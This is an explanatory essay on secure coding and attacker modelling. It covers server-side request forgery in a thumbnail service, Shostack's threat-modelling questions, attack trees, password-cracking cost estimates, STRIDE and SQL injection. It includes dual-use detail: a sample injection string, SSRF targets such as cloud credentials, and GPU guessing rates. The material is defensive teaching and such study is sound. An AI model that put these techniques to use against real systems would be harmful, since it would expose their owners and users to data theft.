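# Secure coding and the modelling of attackers

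## What makes software secure, and what a threat model contains

Secure coding is the practice of writing software that follows its owner's rules even when someone tries to make it break them. It overlaps with ordinary programming, which aims to make software do its job, but a program can do its job perfectly and still let a stranger read the company's files. People disagree about how to prevent this. On one view, nobody can write secure software without understanding the people who will attack it, including what they want, what resources they have and what they will try next. If that is right, an AI system that codes securely needs some understanding of scheming humans, which a system that only makes programs work might not need. Rival views hold that good rules, safer tools or mathematical proof can make software secure without any model of the attacker.

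### Working software and secure software

A program is functionally correct when it does what its specification says on the inputs the specification covers. Programmers check this with tests that compare the program's output with the right answer. Security is a different property, which Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, describe as confidentiality, integrity and availability "under adversarial conditions". This means that secrets stay secret, nobody alters data without permission and the service stays up, even while someone is attacking it.

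Functional correctness and security are different properties. Let E be the set of expected inputs and S(x) the output that the specification requires on input x. The program is functionally correct if it returns S(x) for every x in E. Now let A be everything an opponent can do to the program, including long sequences of odd requests, and let P be the owner's rules. The program is secure if it satisfies P for every a in A.

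A is vastly larger than E, and the opponent can choose any input from it. Suppose one input in a billion triggers a certain bug. The bug hardly matters in ordinary use because few people will ever hit it, but an opponent who knows about it will enter that input every time. The other difference is that S is usually written down, while P often isn't. For example, the specification of an image-resizing tool won't say that the tool must not reveal payroll data.

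Security is correctness against a complete specification. But to complete the specification, someone still has to think of the missing rules, and the way to do that is to ask what could go wrong.

A functional bug tends to show up as a failed test or a crash, while a vulnerability, as Siddiq and colleagues note, can lie dormant until someone exploits it. To test for both, they gave language models 100 Python tasks, each with ordinary tests and extra tests that attempt an attack, and counted a program as secure only if it passed all the ordinary tests and every attack failed. Without the first condition, a program that refuses all requests would count as secure. The second condition covers only the attacks that somebody thought to write a test for.

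### The thumbnail service

Suppose a website lets visitors paste in the web address of a picture. The server fetches the picture, shrinks it and sends back a thumbnail, all in a few lines of code. The programmer tests the service with a large photograph, a dead link and an address that leads to a text file. It handles all three correctly, so it is finished according to its specification.

Then a visitor pastes in the address of a picture on the company's internal network, such as an organisation chart from an administration page. The visitor cannot reach the internal machine directly, but the server can, so it fetches the picture, shrinks it and hands it over. The server has not malfunctioned, since it does the same for everyone. Security people call this flaw server-side request forgery, or SSRF, because the visitor gets the server to send a request that would not get through if the visitor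 sent it. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, on the web developer reference site MDN, works through almost exactly this case.

A service that returns only pictures can still leak other information to an outsider through its error codes and the time it takes to give up on a request. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), an entry in a widely used ranking of web application risks, describes attackers mapping an internal network this way, one connection at a time. If the service returns whatever it fetches without checking that it is a picture, attackers often target the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine looks up information about itself, sometimes including its own access credentials.

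LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, had this flaw. Some of the models accept images, and users could send a link to an image with their question. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the public record of the problem, the image loader fetched any address without checking whether it was internal. Version 0.12.3 fixed this.

A security policy is the set of rules on who may do, see or change what, whether or not anyone wrote them down. For the thumbnail service, the rule is that outsiders may not read internal pages. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) defines a security violation as an act or event that breaches the policy, so there can be no violation without a policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program break such a rule. ITU's *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2015) has nearly the same definition,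 any weakness that can be exploited against a system or its information. An exploit is the input or sequence of actions that uses the flaw to breach the policy. In the thumbnail example, it is one pasted address. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The visitor's text crosses such a boundary when it reaches the server, which then acts on it with its own privileges.

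The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list hosted by the American non-profit MITRE, numbers the kinds of flaw that can become vulnerabilities. *CWE-918* covers SSRF, in which a server receives an address, retrieves what is there, and does not sufficiently ensure that the request goes where it should. Unlike a CWE entry, a CVE record, such as the one for LMDeploy, concerns a single flaw in a single product. SSRF is common. GCVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 6,658 vulnerabilities under CWE-918.

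To repair the thumbnail service, a programmer needs to know three things that aren't in its code: what the server can reach, which depends on where it is installed, which of those things are private, and who may send it requests. If the only users are employees who can already open the internal pages, fetching the organisation chart for them breaks no rule, and the same code in the same building has no vulnerability of this sort (though nobody would want it to reveal the server's own credentials, even to staff). It makes sense, then, that OWASP's 2025 ranking no longer lists SSRF separately. The draft folded it into "Broken Access Control", the category for software that lets people reach what they shouldn't, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025).

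### Four questions

Threat modelling is the habit of gathering such facts deliberately, before an attacker does. The resulting threat model describes what the defender is protecting, from what kinds of action, and what the defender will do about it. The most common procedure comes from Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out four questions, which cover the system, what could go wrong, the response and the quality of the work. Shostack refined the wording from 2006 to 2014 and dislikes people rephrasing it. Here are the questions in his wording, applied to the thumbnail service.

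To answer the question "What are we working on?", a University of Wisconsin-Madison course text has students identify users, components, resources and trust boundaries. For the thumbnail service, most people would draw a visitor, a server and the outside web, with arrows between them. The useful arrow is the one nobody intended, from the server to the internal network, and identifying that connection is most of the task. People also forget the trust boundary between the server and the website that supplies the picture. The visitor may own that website, and a malformed picture file can be used to attack the code that shrinks it.

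Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* suggests working out what can go wrong by asking who the intended user is, and then whether an unintended user could get in or someone could use the system in an unintended way. Checklists such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, help those who get stuck. In the thumbnail service, an attacker could read internal pages, or swap the web address for a file path and read the server's own disk. They could also make the server fetch enormous files until it stops working, or submit a harmless-looking public address that redirects the server to an internal one.

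Shostack allows four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. Eliminating it here might mean dropping the link box and having visitors upload their pictures. Transferring it might mean paying an outside firm to do the fetching, so that the server that fetches strangers' links is no longer on the company's network. The team might accept that strangers can use the service to check whether some public website is up. Shostack thinks it is valuable to know what you've decided not to do, and why.

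The standard advice on mitigation conflicts. The strongest filter is an allowlist, which lets the server contact only a short list of sites, and both MITRE and OWASP recommend it. But a service that makes thumbnails from anywhere on the web can't use a short list, so it is left with a denylist of forbidden internal addresses. OWASP says not to rely on denylists, because attackers have tools for getting round them. MITRE rates them as moderately effective and says a denylist "might be the strongest option available" when the server must reach arbitrary addresses.

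The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both sources also recommend controls in the network itself, which don't depend on reading the address correctly. If the fetching code runs on a machine with no route to anything private and no credentials worth stealing, a visitor who gets past the filter finds nothing valuable to reach or take. This removes the worst of the problem without anyone having to guess which trick the visitor would use, though the server still needs a limit on how much it will download.

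The question "Did we do a good job?" is more than a formality, because a check can fail even when its programmer knows about the attack. According to an April 2026 advisory listed by GCVE, a function in LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, checked that an address was safe and then fetched it with redirects switched on, so a safe address could forward the request to an unsafe one. The programmer who wrote that check knew about server-side request forgery (SSRF). MITRE lists another case in which a filter failed because the software misread internal addresses written in an unusual number format. A test of the fix has to try such cases as well as the addresses the programmer had in mind.

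### Three meanings of "a model of the attacker"

It is not clear that the team has now modelled the attacker, because "threat model" can mean at least three things. Shostack noticed the ambiguity in 2007, when he was helping Microsoft's product teams analyse their designs. Some people who ask about a threat model want to know which attackers you are trying to stop, whereas Microsoft wanted to know which attacks. Much of the argument over secure coding comes from people switching between the phrase's meanings.

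Secure coding can mean working from a list of known weaknesses. A programmer sees that the code fetches a URL supplied by a user, recognizes CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) and applies the recommended fixes. Attackers shaped the list, but a programmer can use it without thinking about them, just as a builder can follow a building code without thinking about fire.

An attacker can be modelled as a worst-case adversary, who is defined only by capabilities and may do anything within them. For the thumbnail service, this is someone who can submit any text, owns any number of public websites, controls which addresses their domain names resolve to, and can time every response, but has no access to the internal network yet. The model doesn't specify the adversary's motives or budget. This adversary is the set A from the definition of security, described as a person. MITRE's advice to assume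 that all input is malicious is a worst-case assumption of this kind, and it works even though nobody believes that all input is malicious.

An attacker model can also be behavioural, using the goals, costs and habits of actual attackers to predict what they will choose to do. According to Shirey's glossary, an adversary is likely to attack only if it has a motive, a method and an opportunity. Some threat-modelling techniques use this kind of model. In Persona non Grata, the team writes up a human attacker's motivation, skills and goals. Security Cards uses a deck of 42 cards that cover attackers' motives and resources, among other things.

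A behavioural model gives different information from a worst-case one. After the LMDeploy advisory came out, the security company Sysdig left a vulnerable copy running as a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's main listing, and that the intruder's first request sought cloud credentials. This is evidence from one intruder and one decoy, and Sysdig sells protection against such attacks. If this is typical, a defender should patch the same day and secure the credentials first. The observation adds nothing to the list of addresses the server should refuse, because the worst-case model already determines that list.

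Practitioners disagree about how much a programmer needs to think like an attacker. Shostack quotes a Microsoft colleague, Larry Osterman, as saying that this takes a special mindset that not everyone can switch into. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, says that threat modeling does not depend on a unique mindset and warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries".

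The distinction matters for AI because only the behavioural model is plainly a human model, meaning a representation inside an AI system from which one could predict human behaviour, beliefs or wishes. A list of weaknesses or a set of permitted moves is not a human model. But knowing what the company regards as private, and who may ask for it, means knowing what the owners want. A coding AI could therefore need a human model to repair the thumbnail service without needing a model of an attacker.

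Two questions remain. The first is whether secure coding needs the list, the worst case or the prediction of real people. The second is whether a coding AI that learns what security requires stays as confined as one that only makes programs work. "Confined" may refer to its knowledge, its skills or its actions.

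## The case that secure coding requires a model of attackers

Cryptographic protocols are very short programs in which computers exchange two to five messages to establish who they are talking to. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham tried to explain why their colleagues kept getting these programs wrong. They blamed the presence of an opponent who can alter the messages at will. Ordinary engineers allow for Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong at random, but a protocol designer has to program Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers on purpose and at the worst possible moment. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier adopted the phrase, and in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) he wrote that a security engineer has to imagine an intelligent and malicious adversary who keeps trying new ways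 to subvert the system.

Put in steps, the argument that grew out of this image goes as follows.

1. An opponent looks for the one case in which a program breaks, so a program that behaves well on average is not safe.
2. Every defence costs something and nobody can afford all of them, so someone has to judge which attacks are worth stopping.
3. That judgement depends on who the opponents are, what they want, what they can spend and how they will react to a defence.
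4. So whoever writes secure software needs a model of the people who will attack it.

The argument has an important gap, because its premises are about security work in general, while its conclusion is about each person who does some of it.

### An opponent who searches

One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframe was busy overnight. According to Anderson and Needham, it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key so they could check PINs on their own. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. This worked because nothing on the strip tied the PIN to the account. He taught other criminals the trick, at least two trials followed, and the bank moved to fully online checking.

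Random faults would hardly ever have exposed this, because damage to a magnetic strip doesn't swap one valid account number for another and leave the rest intact.

Suppose a program has 200 places where a mistake would let an attacker in, and its programmer gets each one right 99 times out of 100, independently. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. An attacker who patiently examines every place gets into the other 87 per cent of such programs.

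Experts find it hard to search their own designs in this way. In 1978 Needham co-designed a protocol that lets two parties, Alice and Bob, prove their identities to each other. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob, so each has shown that they can decrypt messages meant only for them.

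Gavin Lowe found the flaw in the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol seventeen years after it was published. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest Charlie. Charlie decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so Charlie passes it to her unread. She takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and sends the number inside back to Charlie, who forwards it to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this with John Conway's recipe for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two of them at once and relay the moves. The fix, a change of a few characters, is to include Bob's name in his reply. Alice, who was expecting Charlie's name, then sees that something is wrong and stops.

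Both cases support the claim that an opponent's search defeats average-case reliability, but they give much less support to the idea that a designer has to understand attackers as people. Charlie is defined as someone who controls the network and can change any message, and the model leaves out human factors such as money and fear of prison. Anderson and Needham concede that assuming this much control "may seem a bit extreme" and defend it with the history of satellite television. Pirates there replaced a chip that carried messages between the subscriber's card and the rest of the decoder, and the new chip blocked the message that cancels a lapsed subscription. This example shows only that Charlie's powers are realistic, and he remains a worst-case adversary.

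Schneier's foreword supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally. He tells the security engineer to think like an alien, which he describes, borrowing from the science fiction editor John W. Campbell, as something that thinks as well as a human but not like one. Someone who is good at imagining such a mind may still be very bad at predicting what burglars will do.

### Which attacks are worth stopping

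The case for modelling attackers as people starts with the cost of defence. In *Who is the Opponent?*, the second chapter of his standard textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson accepts that engineers can design some components, such as cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries. But nobody can protect a complex real system against every possible threat and still have it do useful work at a reasonable cost. So one of the engineer's first jobs is to identify the likely opponents, with their capabilities and motives, and to ask how certain that assessment is and how it might change.

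Anderson sorts opponents by motive. Governments spy and sabotage, criminals mostly want money, researchers look for flaws out of curiosity, for pay or from conscience, and others, such as stalkers, have personal motives. The biggest service companies have to worry about all of them, while most firms face only some. Woods and Li use the chapter's question as a heading in *Security Engineering*, their lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course.

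Secure coding also requires deciding which flaws to repair. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) distinguish hazards from risks. Code that lets someone overwrite memory is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only if an attacker can get data to it and exploit it reliably. They also argue that removing one flaw is a real improvement in a system with six but irrelevant in a system with 6,000. With that many flaws, choosing the right ones to repair matters more than finding more. Part of that choice doesn't depend on who the attacker is, though, because the code and the network determine whether outside data can reach the flaw.

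Attack trees model an attacker's choice of method. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), they descend from the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991, which resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gave the method its best-known form. The attacker's goal goes at the root, with the ways of reaching it as branches. If the branches are alternatives, reaching the goal costs as much as the cheapest one. If the attacker has to complete all of them, it costs their sum. Schneier takes the minimum for alternatives because the attacker chooses among them, whereas a safety engineer would combine their probabilities because any of them might happen.

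His example is a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough that a bribe would have to be $80,000, a sensible thief will threaten the person instead, which costs $60,000. The raise therefore increases the thief's cost to $60,000, not $80,000.

The same thing happens with software. Suppose a thief wants the payroll file on the internal network of the company that runs the thumbnail service, and has four ways to get it. The prices below are invented. The company can add a filter to the thumbnail service, and it can give staff hardware keys, small devices they must plug in to log on.

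| Way in | No defences | With the filter | With the filter and hardware keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste an internal address into the thumbnail service | $500 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Trick an employee out of a password ($2,000) and get past the texted login code ($3,000) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Get into the office ($6,000) and hide a small computer there ($4,000) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
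| Bribe an employee | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Cheapest** | **$500** | **$5,000** | **$10,000** |

If the file is worth $8,000 to the most likely thief, the filter alone doesn't protect it, because the thief will go after the staff's passwords instead. With both defences, the cheapest way in costs more than the file is worth. The order of spending also matters, because a company that bought the hardware keys first would still have a hole that a thief could exploit for $500. Once the filter is in place, a programmer could spend another month raising that branch from $30,000 to $300,000 without changing the bottom row, and would have no way to see this from the thumbnail code.

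The numbers in an attack tree depend on who the attacker is. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a handbook about securing servers, says that hours may be a better measure than dollars for a skilled cracker who doesn't have to hire anyone. For a dishonest employee, getting into the office costs nothing. For this reason, Schneier wants people to combine attack trees with knowledge about attackers. Organised criminals may accept the risk of jail, while graduate students who probe a system out of boredom usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

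Amenaza, a company that sold the method, went further in *Creating Secure Systems through Attack Tree Modeling* (2003), which presents attack trees as a scientific approach to "predicting human behavior". The prediction is rather thin, since it assumes that attackers know the prices and take the cheapest route they can afford. Only observation can show how well real intruders fit that assumption. But it is still a model of attackers' behaviour, and the company in the example can't choose between the filter and the keys without one.

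### What it costs to guess a password

Password storage shows more exactly where a model of people enters the work and which people it describes.

A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Before hashing, the site mixes a random value, called a salt, into each password, so that a thief has to attack every account separately. At login, the site does the same to what the user typed and compares the results. Someone who steals the file of hashes can't read the passwords from it, but can guess them by hashing one candidate after another on their own machines, where the site can't lock them out.

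If there are N candidates, and the thief has G graphics cards that each make r guesses a second, then trying them all takes

T = N / (G × r)

seconds, and finding the right one takes half that on average.

The rate r depends enormously on the hash. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports tests by the security company Specops in which one RTX 5090, a gaming card, made 219.5 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and fast hash, but only 304,800 against bcrypt, a deliberately slow one. Even the bcrypt figure overstates a thief's likely speed. Bcrypt has a cost setting, each step of which doubles the work, and hashcat, the cracking program the testers used, runs its benchmark at a setting of 5. A more realistic setting of 10 takes 2^5, or 32, times as much work. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on hashcat's forum, maxdha (2025) measured about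 9,900 guesses a second per card at that setting, roughly the benchmark figure divided by 32.

With those two rates, one card needs the following times to try every password of eight random characters.

| Characters used | Candidates | MD5 | bcrypt, setting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10^8 | under a thousandth of a second | 2.8 hours |
| Lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1 second | 244 days |
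| Letters of both cases and digits | 2.2 × 10^14 | 17 minutes | about 700 years |

The table rests on one forum user's measurement, which is weak evidence, but it can be checked against another source. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 can crack an 8-digit passcode in just 3 hours* reports the security firm Hive Systems' finding that twelve RTX 5090s need three weeks to crack a password of eight lower-case letters, close to the twenty days the formula gives.

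If a card costs 50 cents an hour to run, trying every lower-case password against one bcrypt hash costs a thief about $2,900, and trying every mix of letters and digits costs about $3 million. Buying more cards shortens the wait without lowering the bill. The programmer can raise the bill by raising bcrypt's cost setting. OWASP recommends at least 10 and ideally 12 or more, according to NHIMG's *argon2id bcrypt and scrypt choosing the right password hash*, from a site about identity security. Going from 10 to 12 quadruples both the thief's bill and the work the programmer's own server does at every login. To weigh one against the other, the programmer needs some idea of how much a thief might spend. Whether the thief is greedy or vengeful matters only as a clue to that amount.

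The calculation so far treats every candidate as equally likely, which is true only of random passwords. People tend to choose names, dates and words with a digit on the end. A thief who tries the most likely passwords first needs far fewer guesses, and the order of those guesses is a model of how people choose passwords. If someone's password is among the million most common, a single graphics card can find it in less than two minutes, even if it was hashed with bcrypt at setting 10.

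Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes* reports a study by the security company Kaspersky of 231 million leaked passwords. If they were stored as MD5 hashes, an RTX 5090 could crack 48 per cent of them in under a minute and 60 per cent within an hour. Some would be cracked quickly because they are short, since the card can try every string of up to seven letters and digits in one minute, but choosing short passwords is also a human habit.

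In the password problem, the model of human behaviour describes the users, while the attacker appears mainly as a budget and a guessing rate. A defender who knows users' habits can refuse the most common passwords. The programmer who writes the login page can skip the analysis by calling a standard library at setting 12 and rejecting any password on a published list, because somebody else has already considered both the attackers and the users.

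### Requests that break no rule

*The Security Mindset*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, describes Schneier and a friend opening an ant farm made by Uncle Milton Industries. The box held no ants, only a card on which to write the address where the company should send some. The friend was surprised that you can get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to anyone you name. The essay also discusses SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint his on someone else's valuables and call the police. In another example, a student in a security course at the University of Washington noticed that a car dealership had returned her car when she gave her last name.

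Nothing malfunctions in any of these cases. A filter for malformed input would pass the ant card, because the address on it is valid. To see the problem, you have to know that people mind receiving ants they didn't order and suspect that someone might enjoy sending them. Schneier thinks that noticing such problems takes a mindset that involves thinking like an attacker, and that this mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography.

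*Security Mindset*, by a practitioner who has attacked and defended systems for a living since 2000, describes a drill for thinking like an attacker. For every "user story", a short description of something a user should be able to do, developers had to write three "abuser stories" about how someone could misuse it, such as by paying minus $100 to get a refund. The practitioner found that most engineers never took to this way of thinking, but that a team did much better if it had one or two people who did.

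Much online crime works like the ant card. Email is designed to let strangers write to you, and a spam message obeys every rule of the system that delivers it. An order placed with a stolen card number can be identical to one the cardholder would have placed. A payroll clerk who looks up a neighbour's salary has permission to open the file. A security question about a first pet keeps out strangers, but not a former partner who knows the answer.

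Attackers sometimes get in through legitimate users. Anderson describes how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, broke into the Belgian phone company Belgacom in 2010 and 2011. The agency targeted three key technical staff, took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn, and used their administrator privileges to put malware on dozens of servers. The instructions the servers received appeared to come from authorised staff.

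Worst-case reasoning has some use here, since a dealership that assumes anyone may claim any name will start asking for a receipt. But a business that assumed the worst of every email and every order would have to refuse all mail from strangers and close its shop. Honest and dishonest requests look alike, so the defender has to go by what thieves tend to do, such as ordering expensive goods that are easy to resell. This requires a model of thieves' behaviour, which goes out of date because thieves change their habits when they start getting caught. Anderson describes how criminals in the mid-2000s reorganised into specialists, with one gang writing malicious software, another collecting bank credentials and others working out how to turn them into cash.

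In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Schneier imagines an optimistic future in which AI systems find and repair most flaws in code. He thinks attackers would then rely more on targeting users and exploiting loopholes, which are things that a system allows but its designers never anticipated. He calls this speculation and lists several unknowns on the way to that future. If he is right, better code would leave a larger share of security work to people who can predict what other people will do.

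### From the discipline to the single function

Security engineering as a whole needs people who understand attackers. They estimate the cost of each attack in an attack tree, run the fraud department and notice how systems could be misused. It doesn't follow that every act of secure coding needs the same understanding. A country's food safety depends on people who understand bacteria, but a cook can serve safe chicken without that knowledge by using a thermometer.

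Much of the evidence against stretching the view this far comes from writers who hold it. Anderson argues for identifying the opponent in complex systems, and in the same passage exempts components such as cryptography. Anderson and Needham close their paper by recommending mathematical proof and rules of thumb as complementary remedies. Their rule that a message should name the parties who matter to its meaning would have prevented Lowe's attack, and a designer can follow it without being able to find such an attack or having heard of one. The practitioner with the abuser stories later spent years looking for ways to make whole kinds of flaw impossible for developers to introduce, and found workable ones for roughly 80 per cent of web application vulnerabilities. That is one person's estimate and it leaves out a fifth of vulnerabilities, but developers didn't need an attacker's mindset to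 avoid the rest.

Someone who still wants the stronger conclusion could reply that old mistakes can always be checked for, but that, as Anderson and Needham point out, every so often someone comes up with a new twist. There are no rules yet for a new kind of program, so whoever writes the first one has to imagine the attacks. This is true, but it may only require imagining Charlie, the opponent without a personality, since that was enough to expose the flaw in Needham's protocol.

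The better reply is that modelling attackers and writing code are rarely separated so neatly. The programmer of the thumbnail service was asked to let visitors paste in a link, and was given no attack tree with cost estimates. In building the feature, the programmer decided, without noticing, what strangers could reach on the company's network.

Whether secure coding requires a model of attackers depends on how much of the system one person or AI is deciding. A function that compares a typed password with a stored hash needs a good library and a cost setting. But the programmer of an online shop with gift orders, refunds and messages between customers must decide whether a buyer can send a parcel to any address, how often one account can claim a refund, and whether a stranger can write to a child. No list of known weaknesses settles these questions, and answering them sensibly takes some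 idea of what people will try.

Coding AIs get some requests where someone has already ranked the possible attacks and others where nobody has. Schneier expects that people will increasingly ask for entire applications on demand and delete them after use. In that case, nobody will have ranked the attacks beforehand, and only the model writing the code will be in a position to think about who might abuse it.

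## Security through rules, safe languages and design checklists

Adam Shostack, whose four questions many teams use to model threats, has argued for years against telling developers to think like attackers. He used to give that advice himself. His 2016 blog post *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* describes a conversation from 2006, soon after he joined Microsoft. A developer took him aside and said, with a lot of swearing, that he himself had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack wanted him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the product's features in the meantime.

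Many others agree with him that most secure coding can be done without thinking about an attacker. They think programmers should follow rules, use tools that make certain mistakes impossible, and work through a checklist for the rest.

### Advice that developers can't follow

In the 2008 post *Think Like An Attacker?*, Shostack's main complaint about that advice is that most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem. He likes to challenge people to think like a professional chef. Most have no idea how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour, and telling them to try harder doesn't help. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), he adds that people were reluctant to admit they couldn't think like an attacker, because the advice made it sound completely natural. He also guessed that most of the company's practitioners had received at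 most two hours of threat modelling training in the previous few years.

Shostack also objects that people who do try will guess wrong. His 2016 post cites Barack Obama's remark that Libya's tribal divisions had turned out deeper than American analysts expected. Shostack asks why a developer would do better with a foreign military's hackers when a multi-billion-dollar intelligence apparatus can misjudge a society that isn't hiding.

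This argument is weaker than the one about the chef. Forecasting a country's politics is much harder than forecasting that a thief will take the easiest way in, and banks' fraud departments predict thieves well enough to be worth their salaries. Shostack also claims less than his example might suggest. He concedes that defenders have to pay attention to what real attackers do, and denies only that they need to "walk a mile in their shoes". A defender can learn that intruders go for cloud credentials first without having a theory of why.

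Companies that sell the same program to everyone have the further problem that they have no particular attacker to imagine. A word processor may run in a school, a hospital and an embassy, which have different enemies. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert, Shostack and another Microsoft colleague, tells designers of high-risk components that they have to think like all attackers simultaneously. An attacker who combines all the others has no individual traits, so this amounts to assuming a worst-case adversary.

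The cryptographer John Kelsey defended the advice to "think like an attacker" in a comment on the 2008 post. As a consultant, he often found serious flaws by sitting down with a system's designer and asking "why can't I do X?" two or three times. The designer usually had all the information needed to find the attack, but had spent the time collecting reasons why the system was safe. Kelsey wanted the phrase to make designers look for reasons why an attack might work. In his textbook *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2014) lists "think like an attacker" among the dangerous approaches but grants, citing Kelsey, that it may help to get people into the mood. Their positions are close, because Kelsey's question requires designers to stop defending their design for a short time, which is easier than learning how attackers behave.

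### Starting from the diagram

Shostack prefers to start from the design of the software, which its engineers already know. They draw it as a data-flow diagram showing outsiders, processes (running code), data stores (files and databases) and the data flows between them, and they mark the trust boundaries. Here is a first attempt at a diagram of the thumbnail service, with a request log added.

```
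            |                              |
            |                              |
  VISITOR --|-- link -->        -- request-|--> WEBSITE
            |            SERVER            |
          <-|- thumbnail        <- picture-|---
            |              |               |
            |           entries            |
            |              v               |
            |         REQUEST LOG          |
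            |                              |
      trust boundary                trust boundary
```

The team then checks each element against STRIDE, a list of six threats. Hernan and colleagues pair each threat with the security property it violates.

- Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else, and it violates authentication.
- Tampering means changing data or code, and it violates integrity.
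- Repudiation means denying that you did something, and it violates non-repudiation, the ability to show who did what.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality.
- Denial of service violates availability.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers you shouldn't have, and it violates authorisation.

Not every threat applies to every element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* points out that a data store only holds data, so it has no privileges to gain. The method gives the following results for the thumbnail service.

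| Element | Threats to check | What they could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Spoofing, repudiation | Anyone may use the service, so posing as another visitor gains nothing. A visitor who used the service to probe other people's websites may deny it. |
| Website | Spoofing, repudiation | Its domain name may point to an internal machine, which then answers in its place. Its owner may deny having sent a harmful file. |
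| Server | All six | A fake copy of the service collects people's links. A malformed picture overwrites the server's memory. Nobody can tell what the server fetched. The server hands over an internal picture. A gigantic file stops it working. A malformed picture runs its maker's code with the server's privileges. |
| Each of the five flows | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Someone on the network swaps a picture, reads the links or cuts the connection. |
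| Request log | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service, and repudiation because it is a log | An intruder deletes the lines about his visit or reads other people's links. A flood of requests fills the disk. |

That makes 29 items to check for a few lines of code. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 for another tiny diagram but says that many or most of them aren't meaningful, so somebody still has to judge which ones are.

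A programmer with no sense of how criminals think could still fill in most of this table. Even though the diagram leaves out the internal network, the checklist can expose the flaw, because anyone who asks what the server might disclose has to list what it can reach. But a hurried programmer could write "the server holds no secrets" and move on. Hernan and colleagues answer the related excuse that nobody would want the data by assuming that someone will, so the programmer doesn't need a theory of attackers' motives.

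They also admit that the method proves nothing. Parts that are safe on their own can become unsafe in combination, and threats often appear only when two systems are joined. The internal pages, for instance, were safe until the thumbnail server joined their network. When a reviewer of Shostack's 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful. So the case for STRIDE rests mainly on the experience of the people who ran it.

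### A query that can't be injected

A checklist helps people notice a mistake. Some rules go further and make the mistake impossible as long as people follow them.

Suppose the thumbnail service keeps a database of finished thumbnails and lets people look up their own by name. The obvious way to do this is to build a query in the database language SQL by joining pieces of text.

```
query = "SELECT file FROM thumbnails WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
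db.execute(query)
```

If the name is `anna`, the database receives a request for the files whose owner is `'anna'`. But a visitor may type `x' OR '1'='1` as a name, and then the database receives this:

```
SELECT file FROM thumbnails WHERE owner = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The condition 1 = 1 is true for every row, so the database returns everybody's files.

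Parameterised queries avoid the need to filter out dangerous names. A ban on quotation marks would reject names such as O'Brien, and a more sophisticated filter would have to cover every trick an attacker might use.

```
db.execute("SELECT file FROM thumbnails WHERE owner = ?", [name])
```

Here the program sends the command and the name separately. The database first works out the structure of the command, which compares the owner column with a single value, marked by a question mark. It then fills in the name without reading it as SQL. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an owner with that name and finds none.

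As defined earlier, A is everything an opponent can do. When a program builds a command by joining text, the command's structure depends on which input from A arrives. A parameterised query has the same structure for every input in A, including inputs nobody has thought of yet, so the programmer doesn't have to model the person typing.

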